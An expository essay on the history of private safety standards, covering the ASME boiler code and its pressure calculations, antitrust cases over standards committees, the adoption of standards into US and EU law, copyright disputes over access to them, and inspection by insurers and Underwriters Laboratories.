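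Several railway managers wanted inspection requirements for locomotive boilers to differ from those for stationary boilers. This was reasonable, because Congress had put locomotives in interstate service under federal inspection in 1911. ASME took four advisers from its railway subcommittee, and the first code covered only stationary boilers.

In 1914 John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, wrote to ASME to protest against "propaganda for state control of boiler design". According to ASME, he also accused the society of underhand dealing and of trying to sabotage his company and others. The accusation may have been unfair, but it was not absurd, because three of his competitors had helped to write rules that could make his designs illegal to sell.

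The code is dated both 1914 and 1915 because it appeared in stages. ASME's *Report of the committee to formulate standard specifications* (1914) was a 114-page preprint. The committee submitted its final report to the society's council on 13 February 1915, and ASME published the code that year as the "1914 edition".

### Calculating a safe pressure

The code's basic rule for a boiler shell is

*P* = (*TS* × *t* × *E*) / (*R* × *FS*)

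where *P* is the maximum allowable working pressure in pounds per square inch. Here are the other terms, with figures for a fairly large boiler.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *TS* | Tensile strength: the pull at which the steel breaks, per square inch of cross-section | 55,000 psi |
| *t* | Minimum thickness of the plate | 0.5 inch |
| *E* | Efficiency: the strength of the lengthwise joint as a share of the strength of solid plate | 0.85 |
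| *R* | Inside radius of the shell | 36 inches |
| *FS* | Factor of safety | 5 |

The numerator is 23,375 and the denominator is 180, so the boiler may run at up to about 130 psi. The rule comes from the same thin-cylinder formula as the 1852 steamboat limit. It limits the stress around the shell to one fifth of *TS* × *E*, the stress that would break the joint.

The tensile strength had to come from tests. The steel maker pulled one sample from every plate until it broke and bent another cold through 180 degrees. A third was heated to a light cherry red, quenched in water, and then bent too. The steel maker then stamped each plate with the minimum strength for its grade, so that the boiler maker and the inspector could use the same number in the formula. If the shell had several rings of plate, the weakest ring set the limit for the boiler.

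Efficiency takes more work, because a riveted joint can fail in several ways. Suppose a boiler has plates three eighths of an inch thick and a lap seam with two rows of steel rivets. Each rivet is 15/16 of an inch across, and the rivets in each row are 3.25 inches apart. A strip of solid plate 3.25 inches wide would break at about 67,000 pounds. With the code's figures for steel, the same width of joint could fail in these ways:

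- The plate tears between the rivet holes, at about 47,700 pounds.
- The rivets shear, at about 60,700 pounds.
- The rivets crush the plate in front of them, at about 66,800 pounds.

The efficiency is based on the lowest figure, so it is 47,700 / 67,000, or about 0.71. Bigger rivets would be harder to shear but would leave less plate between the holes.

With this joint and steel of 55,000 psi, a boiler of the same diameter and plate thickness as the one at Brockton would have a pressure limit of about 81 psi. In theory, a sound one would not burst until about 407 psi. But the formula assumes that the plate is whole, and a hidden crack reduces the thickness of metal holding the seam together. If a crack left only a fifth of the thickness, the seam could fail at its permitted pressure or below it, because stress concentrates at the tip of a crack.

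The factor of safety covers whatever the other terms leave out. Plates rust, tests of samples miss some flaws, holes raise the stress around them, gauges drift, and repeated heating weakens the metal. Pressure can also exceed the limit, and the code allowed it to go 6% over while the safety valves were blowing. The committee chose the number five by judgement from experience and could not derive it from theory. The boiler that Congress took as its benchmark in 1852 would have had a factor of about 3.5, assuming a seam efficiency of 0.71 and iron that broke at 45,000 psi, the code's figure for wrought iron of unknown strength.

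No plausible factor of safety would have protected against cracks that could run almost through a plate, so the code banned lengthwise lap seams on new power boilers more than 36 inches across. Makers had to use butt joints, which keep the shell round because the plates meet edge to edge, with rivets passing through a strap on each side. Smaller boilers could still have lap seams, but only up to 100 psi. These were design standards, but in a few places the code accepted a performance test instead. For example, a maker could leave out the stays that stiffened certain small drum heads if it first built one without them and burst it with water pressure to show a factor of safety of at least five.

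### Interpretations and revisions

The committee recommended that ASME appoint a permanent committee to succeed it and revise the rules as "the state of the art advances". The new committee was to meet at least every two years and hear all interested parties. But it had to meet far more often, because the rules left many questions open and an inspector and a maker might read the same paragraph differently.

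By the 1920s, the committee was meeting monthly to answer questions about the code. Anyone could write to the secretary, C. W. Obert, who copied each question to every member. The committee agreed on a reply at a meeting and sent it to ASME's council for approval. The society then answered the inquirer. It also printed the reply, without the inquirer's name, in its magazine, *Mechanical Engineering*, so small firms could read the same answers as large ones.

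Revisions had expanded the code to more than 16,000 pages by 2001, and over 800 volunteers now work on it at any one time, according to ASME. The committees also issue "code cases", which allow materials and methods that the existing rules do not cover. As steel, welding and testing improved, the committees lowered the factor of safety for many boilers and pressure vessels to 4 by the 1950s and to 3.5 in 1999. Under the formula above, the allowed pressure for the example boiler would rise from 130 psi to about 162 and then 186.

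### Hydrolevel and the misuse of an interpretation

Interpretations of the boiler code were valuable to sellers because a customer who heard that a product violated it would probably buy something else, even if the report was wrong.

In the 1960s a small company, Hydrolevel, began selling a low-water fuel cutoff, a device that shuts off the fuel if a boiler's water falls too low. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated this market for decades with a device that used a float that dropped with the water. Hydrolevel's device used an electronic probe and a short time delay, so that ordinary surging of the water would not shut the boiler down. In 1971 Hydrolevel won an important M&M customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

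An M&M vice-president, John James, was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. Its chairman, T. R. Hardin, worked for Hartford, the boiler insurer. The code required a cutoff to stop the fuel when the water reached the lowest visible part of the gauge glass. A cutoff with a delay could meet that rule if it was mounted high enough. M&M executives discussed the matter with Hardin and sent ASME a letter asking about the rule. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, as chairman, and he prepared the answer without referring the question to the full subcommittee.

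The reply, signed by a staff member, went out on ASME's letterhead in April 1971. It warned that a time delay left no positive assurance that the water would stay at a safe level. M&M's salesmen used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device did not meet the code. Hydrolevel learned of the letter in 1972 and asked for a correction. James, by then chairman of the subcommittee, stayed out of its discussion but helped draft a critical sentence in the second reply. That letter conceded that the code did not forbid time delays, but it did not undo the damage to Hydrolevel's sales.

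Hydrolevel sued under the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade and lets victims claim three times their losses. M&M's parent company and Hartford settled. ASME went to trial and lost. The Supreme Court upheld its liability, six to three, in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982).

ASME argued that it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. Justice Blackmun, writing for the majority, relied on apparent authority, the rule that an organisation is liable when its agents misuse the positions it gave them. Customers trusted the letter because it came from ASME. The society was also best placed to prevent abuse, and the threat of damages would give it a reason to. Chief Justice Burger agreed with the result but not with all of this reasoning. Justice Powell, dissenting with Justices White and Rehnquist, thought it unfair to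 impose triple damages on a non-profit society that had not meant to help one competitor against another. He also feared that the ruling would discourage useful work on standards.

Powell's worry was reasonable, since volunteers do most of this work. But ASME could easily have stopped the scheme. In the 1920s, it had several people read inquiries and printed the answers. The same practice would have made the first letter harder to arrange and much easier for Hydrolevel to discover.

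### Allied Tube and the packed meeting

The NFPA's National Electrical Code includes rules for the tubing that protects electric wires in buildings. Many states and cities adopt the code into law. In 1980 the NFPA was considering whether to approve plastic (PVC) tubing. A subsidiary of Indian Head made PVC tubing, and Allied Tube & Conduit was the largest American maker of steel tubing.

PVC tubing was cheaper to install and less likely to cause a short circuit, but there was a scientific basis for concern that it might burn and give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. One of the NFPA's expert panels approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority of the members present at the annual meeting.

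Allied and other steel interests recruited 230 people to join the NFPA, attend the meeting and vote no, and spent more than $100,000 on their membership, registration and attendance. Allied's 155 recruits included staff from divisions that sold no electrical products, and the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all the recruits voted no, the other members favoured it by 390 to 164.

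Indian Head appealed to the NFPA's board, which replied that the steel group had circumvented the rules but not broken them. A jury later awarded Indian Head $3.8 million for lost profits, before the damages were tripled.

In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), Allied claimed the protection that antitrust law gives to lobbying. The *Noerr* doctrine, named after a 1961 case, allows companies to jointly ask a legislature for a law that would hurt their competitors. Allied argued that influencing the electrical code was similar because so many governments adopted it. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two. It reasoned that the NFPA was a private association whose members included firms with a financial stake in the result, and that no government had made it answerable to the public.

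The holding was fairly narrow. It applied where a firm with an economic interest exercises decision-making power in a private association of market participants, and the resulting standard harms a competitor through its own force in the market. Indian Head's damages covered that harm, not sales lost because governments had adopted the code. Justice Brennan's majority opinion also left firms free to argue their case with accurate scientific evidence. Justice White, joined by Justice O'Connor, dissented and thought the ruling would make companies afraid to help write standards.

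The fire risk complicates the case because Allied may have been right about the fumes. A firm with something to sell can still find a real danger in a rival's product. But the recruits did not help the NFPA judge that danger. None of them spoke at the meeting to explain their opposition, and they had come to vote as their leaders told them.

### Antitrust law and committee procedure

Any safety standard restrains trade to some extent, because it excludes products that fail to meet it. The boiler code, for example, excluded large new boilers with lap seams. Courts generally allow such standards because buyers benefit, but they look at how the standards body made its decision. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke* (1961), a burner maker alleged that a gas association had arbitrarily denied its product a seal of approval, that competitors had taken part in the decision, and that gas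 companies would not supply fuel for burners without the seal. The Supreme Court held that this conduct, if proven, could violate the Sherman Act.

Standards bodies have several ways to prevent a repeat of these cases.

| Weak point | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| One official can answer an inquiry alone | Several people without a stake in the answer must approve it |
| A member rules on a competitor's product | Members disclose their employers and stay out of both the vote and the drafting |
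| A seller circulates a private letter | The body publishes every question and reply |
| The injured firm hears too late, or has nowhere to go | Anyone affected can ask for reconsideration and then appeal |
| A company brings in new voters | Only people who joined well before the meeting may vote |
| One industry dominates the committee | A cap limits the share of seats for each interest |

ASME now publishes its interpretations and says that anyone aggrieved by one may appeal to the responsible committee. The NFPA lets people vote at its technical meeting only after 180 days of membership, and it limits each interest to a third of the voting seats on a technical committee. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits many US standards bodies, uses the same limit as its usual test of balance for safety standards. ASME's committee of 1911 would have failed that test, because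 boiler makers held three of the eight seats.

A cap on seats helps only if the categories match people's real interests. A consultant may earn most of his fees from manufacturers, and an insurer can side with a large client, as Hardin's part in the Hydrolevel affair suggests. Appeals also take time and money. Indian Head used the NFPA's appeal process and lost, because the board's test was whether anyone had broken the letter of the rules.

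Congress later reduced the risk for the bodies themselves. Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, courts must weigh the benefits of their standards work against the harm to competition. A body that notifies the federal antitrust authorities in advance can limit its liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. To qualify, its procedures must have the qualities set out in Circular A-119. The act does not protect the companies that take part, so a company that acted as Allied did would still face triple damages.

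### Private and public safety standards compared

Even a balanced committee might settle for what the industry already did. The political scientist Ross Cheit tested this suspicion in *Setting Safety Standards* (1990) by comparing four private standards with government rules on the same hazards: dust explosions in grain elevators, fires in aviation, wood stoves, and gas heaters without a flue.

Cheit found that private standards were not always laxer than government ones, and that the clearer difference was in timing. Private bodies tended to take up a hazard before government agencies did and then revise their standards repeatedly. Agencies often acted after accidents or political pressure, and found it hard to change a rule once they had issued it.

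Federal rules and private standards could overlap, as they did for gas heaters. A heater without a flue can use up the oxygen in a closed room. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency, required an automatic shut-off sensor in 1980. It withdrew the rule a few years later and relied on a private standard that also required the sensor.

Making grain elevators safer took more government pressure. Dust that settles on floors and beams can feed an explosion, and cleaning it up costs money every day. In 1987 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator, required employers to act when dust in the most dangerous areas was more than an eighth of an inch deep. The grain industry challenged the rule in court. A private committee's industry members would have had the same reason to resist this limit, and the committee could not have forced anyone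 to obey it.

Four pairs are too few to show how often private standards are better than public ones in general, and Cheit compared the standards and how they were developed, but not how many people were hurt under each. Still, his cases count against the assumption that a committee with industry members will always write a weak standard. The boiler code fits his findings reasonably well. The committee was lenient toward existing boilers, but it also prohibited large new power boilers from using the type of seam that had failed at Brockton, at some cost to the manufacturers on the committee.

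## How private standards became law

ASME's boiler code became compulsory only where a state or city gave it legal force. Governments had several ways to do this.

### Copying a standard or citing it

The most direct method is to copy the standard into the law. California's Industrial Accident Commission did this in its draft safety orders of 1916, which reproduced ASME's rules with some changes. People could then read the rules in the orders, and officials could alter any paragraph that did not suit local conditions. But every alteration makes the state's rules differ from other states' rules, and the state has to amend its text whenever the committee improves the original.

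Citing a specific edition takes less work but delays the adoption of revisions. On 17 August 2026, New Jersey adopted the 2024 edition of the National Standard Plumbing Code with its own amendments, according to Contractor's *New Jersey Adopts 2024 National Standard Plumbing Code*. The code's committee works on a three-year cycle, so the next edition was probably only about a year away when New Jersey acted. Federal agencies also have to cite a specific edition, and later revisions have no legal force until the agency adopts them.

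A law can instead refer to whatever edition is current, as Alabama's boiler rules do for the National Board's inspection code. Courts have sometimes objected to giving a private committee this much power over the law. In *State v. Crawford* (1919), the Kansas Supreme Court struck down a law that required electric wiring to follow the National Electrical Code. The court reasoned that if legislators wanted a rule from the code, they should copy it into a bill and pass it like any other.

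In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court raised a related objection to a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest. The Court said the law let private parties regulate people whose interests might conflict with theirs. John C. Parker had said much the same about his competitors on the boiler committee. American courts have generally been more tolerant of laws that adopt a dated edition of a standard, because the legislature can read the text before adopting it.

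### Standards as evidence in court

A standard can affect a negligence suit even where no government has adopted it. The court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and many American courts admit industry standards as evidence of what that means. The New Jersey Supreme Court accepted safety codes for this purpose in *McComish v. DeSoi* (1964). A jury can discount an outdated standard more easily than an inspector enforcing a regulation can, but a company cannot know in advance how much weight the jury will give the standard.

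Following usual industry practice is not a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, but few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry might be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

### How the boiler code spread

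Massachusetts published its own boiler rules in 1908, and Ohio passed a boiler law in 1911. After ASME published its code, most American states and territories and most Canadian provinces eventually made it law, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*. Some were slow to act, such as South Carolina, which passed its Boiler Safety Act in 2005, a century after the Brockton explosion.

States that adopted the same code could still require their own inspectors and their own stamps on each boiler, so the system was not uniform. C. E. Gorton chaired the American Uniform Boiler Law Society, which campaigned for states to adopt the code. He described seeing a boiler with 22 stamps.

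In 1919, chief inspectors formed the National Board to deal with this problem. C. O. Myers, Ohio's chief inspector and the main organiser, summed up its aims as "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". An inspector commissioned by the board examined a boiler while the maker was building it. The maker then stamped it with a National Board number and filed a report with the board. Officials in another state could rely on that inspection instead of sending someone to the factory. Registration cost 25 cents for the smallest boilers and $3 for those over 500 horsepower.

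Brennan records that by 1924 the board had commissioned 338 inspectors and authorised 75 manufacturers, who had put its stamp on 20,000 boilers. By its centenary in 2019, the board had received 59 million reports and estimated that it registered 90% of the boilers and pressure vessels made in North America. These figures show how widely the shared system spread, but they do not measure its effect on explosions.

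Myers called the board "the enforcement body of the ASME Boiler Code Committee", an odd description from a state official because it implied that public inspectors served a private committee. Each inspector's power came from his own state, and the board could not force a state to accept a boiler. The board succeeded partly because manufacturers wanted it to. A single stamp saved them money, as a common pipe thread did, so there was a commercial reason to accept a safety rule that might otherwise have met resistance.

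### The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970

Boiler rules had spread state by state, but in 1970 Congress made hundreds of private standards compulsory through a single law. The Occupational Safety and Health Act required the Secretary of Labor to adopt existing national consensus and federal standards within two years. He could leave out a standard if it would not make workers safer.

Agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them. Congress waived this procedure for the initial standards, partly on the grounds that the private committees had already consulted the people affected. Under the act, a standard counted as a consensus standard only if the committee that wrote it had considered diverse views. The new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its first large set of standards on 29 May 1971, a month after the act took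 effect.

The committees had written many of these standards for people who could judge for themselves when to follow them. Some looked absurd as law, such as the requirements that employers provide toilet seats with open fronts and keep ice from touching drinking water. In 1978, OSHA revoked 928 provisions it considered unnecessary.

A more serious difficulty was that voluntary standards often say a company "should" do something, which is advice. OSHA changed "should" to "shall" in one such standard, and a federal appeals court refused to enforce the result in *Usery v. Kennecott Copper* (1977). The shortcut allowed OSHA to adopt only what a committee had agreed on, and this committee had agreed to a recommendation rather than a requirement.

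OSHA also found it much harder to update the standards than to adopt them, because the waiver had expired. Its rule on compressed-air tanks still named the 1968 edition of the ASME code more than fifty years later. ASME had since lowered the factor of safety, so a tank that met the newest code might not meet the 1968 edition. OSHA eased this by not penalising employers who followed a newer standard that protected workers at least as well.

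Many of OSHA's chemical exposure limits came from a list that a private association of industrial hygienists had published in 1968 and that federal rules for government contractors had already adopted. The list became law with hardly any examination, but OSHA needed detailed evidence to replace it. In 1989, the agency tried to introduce new or stricter limits for 376 substances in a single rule. A federal appeals court threw the rule out in 1992, mainly because OSHA had not shown that each limit was justified.

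### The 1995 act on federal use of standards

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 wrote Circular A-119's preference for consensus standards into law. An agency that writes its own standard instead must explain its reasons to the White House budget office. The act applies to government purchases as well as regulation.

Unlike the 1970 act, it did not make any particular standard binding. An agency that wants to put a private standard in a regulation still has to propose it and take comments. People outside the committee can then object, but the agency may take years to consider a new edition. Federal law also requires the agency to make sure that a cited standard is "reasonably available" to the people it affects, though not necessarily free.

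### Europe's New Approach

In May 1985, ministers of the European Community's member states adopted the New Approach, under which laws set out only the essential safety requirements and private standards bodies write the technical details. Until then, the Community had tried to write detailed technical rules for many products into its own laws. Every member state had to agree to the rules, and negotiations could last for years.

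The first law to use the method, in 1987, covered simple pressure vessels, mainly welded tanks for compressed air. Manufacturers did not have to follow the European standard for these tanks, but departing from it meant more work and more uncertainty. If a manufacturer followed the standard, authorities had to presume that its tanks met the law unless someone showed otherwise. For larger tanks, it could also choose to have an approved inspection body check the design documents, while a manufacturer that used another design had to submit a prototype for examination.

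The European Commission first asks a standards body, usually CEN or, for electrical products, CENELEC, to write a standard. The European standard that the body adopts in response is called a harmonised standard. The Commission then assesses the text and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Only then is a product that follows the standard presumed to meet the law. Member states can object to a standard they consider inadequate, and the Commission can withdraw it from the list. There are more than 3,600 harmonised standards, according to a Commission proposal published by Europaudvalget (2025), the Danish parliament's European affairs committee. The EU's AI Act uses the same method.

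The New Approach allows designs that the committee did not foresee, which direct incorporation often does not. It also makes the law depend on a private committee finishing its work. The Commission now lists long delays in standard-setting among the ten worst barriers to trade within the EU, according to *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*, by KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety interests in standards work.

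When no suitable standard is available, the Commission can adopt its own technical rule, called a common specification. This lets it act when a standards committee is slow. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, recommends reserving these rules for exceptional cases and adding safeguards for openness and participation. This caution is reasonable because an official who writes a specification in a hurry may know less about the product than the committee does.

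### Paying to read the law

Many standards bodies fund their work by selling copies of their standards. When a standard becomes law, people may have to buy a copy, or at least ask a private owner's permission, to find out what the law requires. American courts have debated this since 1980, as the Congressional Research Service's *Copyright in Standards Incorporated by Reference into Law* (2025) explains.

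| Year | Federal appeals court | Who copied what | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | First Circuit | A rival publisher printed Massachusetts's building code, based on a private model | Lifted an order against the rival and suggested that anyone could copy the code |
| 1994 | Second Circuit | A company used a guide to used-car values that state insurance rules cited | The guide kept its copyright |
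| 1997 | Ninth Circuit | A publisher wanted to print the medical billing codes that a federal agency required | The codes kept their copyright |
| 2002 | Fifth Circuit | A website owner posted the model building code of two Texas towns | The code lost its protection as law |
| 2023 | D.C. Circuit | A non-profit posted standards cited in law | Non-commercial posting was fair use |
| 2026 | Third Circuit | A for-profit website posted standards cited in a building code | Posting was probably fair use |

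The non-profit in the 2023 case was Public.Resource.Org, which publishes laws and standards online. Several standards bodies, including ASTM and the NFPA, sued it in 2013. In 2020, while that case was still going on, the Supreme Court ruled against the state of Georgia in another dispute with the group. The court held that legislators cannot own copyright in what they write as part of their job, because "no one can own the law". But private committees had written the ASTM and NFPA standards, so the ruling did not settle the standards bodies' case.

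The D.C. Circuit relied instead on fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission. A court considers the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the user copied and the effect on the market. Public.Resource.Org was informing the public about the law and made no profit. The court accepted that free copies would probably reduce demand, but found the evidence of actual losses inconclusive. It upheld a ruling that copying 184 of the 217 standards in dispute was fair use.

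The Third Circuit went further on 7 April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Third Circuit Lets Site Keep Building Codes Online During Suit*, 2026). UpCodes, the company in that case, lets anyone with an account read standards for free but charges for tools such as annotation. ASTM objected to UpCodes posting ten standards that Philadelphia had never cited directly. The city had adopted the International Building Code, another private text, which cited the standards. A builder could therefore have to follow a document two steps removed from the city's own law. *For-profit company can republish ASTM standards incorporated by reference into law* (Tushnet, 2024) records that the trial court had noted that states and cities had no equivalent of the federal rule on availability, and that these standards had not been free to read online before UpCodes posted them.

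The U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) summarises the appeal. ASTM had updated nine of the ten standards since the building code cited them, and UpCodes still showed the old versions. The judges could not tell whether this hurt sales of the new versions, or how much of ASTM's income came from standards that governments had made law. They refused to order UpCodes to take the standards down during the lawsuit, but left the final decision open.

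This reasoning depends partly on the law being out of date, because engineers may still buy the newest edition when the free copy is an old one. If states kept their laws current by routinely adopting new editions, the free copy would compete directly with the one on sale, which could make the funding problem worse.

### Would free access ruin the standards bodies?

The standards bodies argue that someone has to pay for their staff, meetings and revisions. Pauley, testifying for the NFPA, told Congress that copyright income spares taxpayers the cost. If sales collapsed, a standards body might also come to depend on fees from the companies its rules affect, which could make it easier for those companies to capture it. But the bodies have yet to prove heavy losses in court. The NFPA already lets people read its standards online for free and charges them to print or download, so at least some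 bodies seem able to stay solvent while allowing free reading.

The proposed Pro Codes Act would make something like the NFPA's arrangement a general rule. A standard cited in law would keep its copyright if its owner let people read it online for free. In 2024 the bill won a majority in the House but not the two-thirds majority that the procedure required. Senators reintroduced it on 19 March 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *As ‘Pro Codes Act’ is Reintroduced, Opponents Warn of Threats to Standards* (2026).

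ASME opposes the bill. *Written Testimony of John Delli Venneri* (2026) argues on the society's behalf that even a local official could trigger the requirement by citing a standard, and that ASME could not prevent it. ASME would then have to publish the text for free or lose its copyright, which might violate the constitutional rule that government must pay for property it takes. This concern is fair for a specialised standard written for private buyers. It is weaker for the boiler code, because its supporters spent years persuading states to adopt it. Some courts have rejected the argument about taking property for this reason, although none has decided a formal claim.

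Public.Resource.Org also brought the dispute to Europe. In 2018, it and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, but the EU's Court of Justice overturned that decision on 5 March 2024. The court had already held in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and it found an overriding public interest in disclosing the requested standards.

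CEN and CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) stressed that the court had left copyright alone, while the applicants' lawyers predicted a "full reset" of the European system (Euronews, 2024). The ruling was narrower than the lawyers suggested, since a right to obtain a document from the Commission does not include a right to republish it. Still, it weakened the case for charging people to read a standard. CEN and CENELEC (2025) later endorsed free reading, provided they kept their copyright.

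A later case concerned the international standards that EU law requires manufacturers to use when measuring tar and nicotine in cigarette smoke. The court had ruled in 2022 that such standards bind the general public only if the Official Journal publishes them, as Kanevskaia notes in *Is it really all about the money?*. According to CEN and CENELEC (2026), which have an interest in this reading, a further judgment on 21 April 2026 again emphasised the public's need for access and did not decide who holds copyright.

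Many European standards reproduce international ones, so free access in Europe can affect sales elsewhere. In December 2024, ISO and IEC sued the Commission for agreeing to release their standards. They complained that it had neither consulted them nor separately considered the public interest in disclosing international standards, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025). Meanwhile, the Commission was preparing to revise the EU's standardisation law. Guillaume Roty, the Commission's head of standards policy, told a hearing of the EESC (2026), an EU advisory body, that the revision should speed up standard-setting and implement the court's rulings on access.

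## Testing and inspection by insurers, laboratories and associations

Someone had to inspect the machines whether or not a standard became law. Britain's first private boiler inspectors had no agreed code, so they relied mainly on their own judgement. Boiler owners paid for the inspectors' visits through an association in Manchester.

### The Manchester Steam Users' Association

William Fairbairn was a Manchester engineer who built boilers and often gave evidence at inquests after explosions. He thought explosions had ordinary mechanical causes that an inspector could usually find in time. He first wanted an association under local or national government, but by 1853 he wanted boiler owners to run it, because he expected manufacturers to accept that more readily. He later told a French engineer that one reason for founding the association was "to prevent Government interference", according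 to a chapter of his biography hosted on the Electric Scotland website.

The association formally opened in January 1855 with 271 members. Its inspectors checked the construction and wear of members' boilers and sent each owner a written list of defects, which the owner could ignore. The association also described the defects in monthly reports without naming the firms.

By the 1870s the association also guaranteed the boilers it approved. If one exploded, the association would pay for up to £300 of damage to the boiler and nearby property, except damage by fire. The guarantee was mainly a pledge that the inspections were serious. Owners whose boilers were not approved got no guarantee but could keep using them. In 1874 the association had 768 members, 2,689 boilers under inspection and an income of £5,236, or nearly £2 per boiler.

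The association had no shareholders who could profit from fewer or quicker visits. Its members elected an unpaid committee of steam users to run it. But the inspectors worked for the people whose boilers they inspected, and a member who disliked a strict report could leave.

Fairbairn also wanted the association to do research. His colleagues removed this from the programme, so he did the work himself with a grant from the Royal Society. Many British boilers had the fire in a tube running through the water, and the pressure could crush the tube. In his experiments, longer tubes collapsed more easily. Stiff iron rings around the tube solved the problem cheaply. In a boiler 24 feet long, two rings cut the unsupported length to 8 feet, which roughly tripled the resistance to collapse.

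Inspectors now knew to look for these rings, but Fletcher, the association's engineer, complained that boiler owners in Cornwall would not fit them because they believed a boiler could burst only if it ran short of water. He also admitted that voluntary inspection had not reached enough boilers. About 50 a year were still exploding across the country, killing 60 to 70 people. In 1875 and 1876 the association asked the government for a tribunal that would investigate every explosion and could prosecute those responsible. It still opposed compulsory inspection, and had helped defeat a bill that would have put every boiler under the Board of Trade's inspectors.

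### Insurance companies as inspectors

Commercial insurers soon offered inspections too. Longridge, the Manchester association's first chief engineer, later wrote the Steam Boiler Assurance Company's engineering reports, according to Elton Engineering Books, an antiquarian bookseller.

Hartford Steam Boiler brought combined boiler insurance and inspection to the United States in 1866. Its inspectors examined each boiler before the company insured it and again at intervals afterward. They looked for corrosion, cracks, broken stays and thick scale, and checked that the safety valve could open at the right pressure. If they found a dangerous fault, Hartford could ask the owner to repair the boiler or run it at a lower pressure, and could suspend the policy until the owner did so. Hartford paid the inspectors, and it wanted to avoid claims for explosions but also to keep its customers.

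Insured boilers were not always inspected internally. A boiler that exploded at Halifax, in Yorkshire, had been insured since its installation in 1871 but had gone more than four years without an internal examination. *Steam Boilers*, an 1880 New Zealand newspaper article in Papers Past, took the case from a report by the Manchester association's chief engineer. The association competed with insurers and had an interest in publicising their failures, but this was still a serious lapse for a company whose business depended on boilers not exploding.

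### What a water-pressure test can miss

For a water-pressure test, the inspector fills the boiler with cold water, lets out the air and raises the pressure above the normal working level, typically to one and a half times as high. The inspector then looks for leaks and permanent bulges. Cold water hardly compresses, so it stores little energy. If a plate gives way, the pressure drops almost at once, and the boiler leaks instead of exploding.

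Passing the test shows that the boiler could withstand that pressure on that day. Suppose a boiler starts with a factor of safety *F*, and corrosion then reduces its plates evenly from thickness *t*₀ to *t*. In a test at *k* times the working pressure, it passes if

*t* / *t*₀ > *k* / *F*

A boiler with half-inch plates and a factor of safety of 5 would pass a test at one and a half times its working pressure until the plates had thinned to 0.15 inch, a loss of 70 percent of their thickness. At 0.1 inch, it would burst in ordinary use. This simple calculation leaves out the effects of heat.

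Marten, who collected records of British boiler explosions, reported that old boilers known to be dangerously corroded had passed tests at double their working pressure. He thought such tests useful for checking the workmanship of new boilers, and for locomotive boilers, which were too cramped to enter. For other boilers, he preferred frequent examination of every part, inside and out. He was chief engineer of an insurer that sold such examinations, so he had a commercial interest in recommending them, but the arithmetic supports his preference.

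An inspector first had to reach the metal. Brickwork hid much of a typical factory boiler, and the spaces around it were sometimes too narrow for a man to enter. Marten described one set of boilers that the owner had covered with ashes to keep in the heat. Rain and leaks under the ashes made the tops dangerously thin in less than two years.

Even when people could see a defect, they sometimes misjudged it. At Aberaman in Wales, acidic water from iron mines had been corroding two boilers for about eight years. People had watched the damage grow but thought it too slight to be dangerous, and in 1864 both boilers exploded together.

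Other faults developed too quickly for a yearly inspection to catch. In the same year a boiler exploded at Dudley after six weeks without cleaning. Scale had built up three inches deep at the bottom and kept water off the plate, which overheated, bulged and thinned from half an inch to about a sixteenth of an inch.

### Underwriters Laboratories and the electrical label

Inspectors could examine boilers one at a time, but not every switch, fuse and lamp socket in a city. Fire insurers and William Merrill founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. Merrill was an electrical engineer who had come to Chicago to inspect wiring around the time of the 1893 World's Fair. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) treats UL as a precedent for insurer-backed standards for AI agents.

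UL tested samples that manufacturers submitted, and the manufacturers paid for the tests. The tests depended on what the product was meant to do. UL might overload a fuse to see whether it cut off the current without starting a fire. In the test that became usual for fire doors, UL fixed the door in the wall of a furnace, raised the temperature along a set curve to about 1,700°F after an hour, and then turned a fire hose on it. The door failed if it fell out or opened too far. If the sample passed, UL added the product to its published list, and the maker could label products of the same design.

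The label was useful only if the factory kept making what UL had tested. Early in the twentieth century, UL began sending its own inspectors to factories, where they compared current production with the approved design and took more samples for testing. If a product had changed for the worse, UL could withhold labels or remove the product from its list.

On these visits, inspectors could catch a cheaper material or a missing part more easily than an occasional faulty item, because a change in design affects every item. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of a factory's switches are faulty and the inspector picks 20 at random. The chance that all 20 are sound is 0.98²⁰, or about two thirds. Comparing products with the approved design is therefore at least as important as the extra tests.

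UL's laboratory staff did not work for the manufacturers, and fire insurers stood to lose money if the staff passed bad products. This protection weakened once testing fees covered UL's costs, because UL then depended on firms that wanted their products to pass. But those firms would have gained little from a label that building inspectors no longer trusted.

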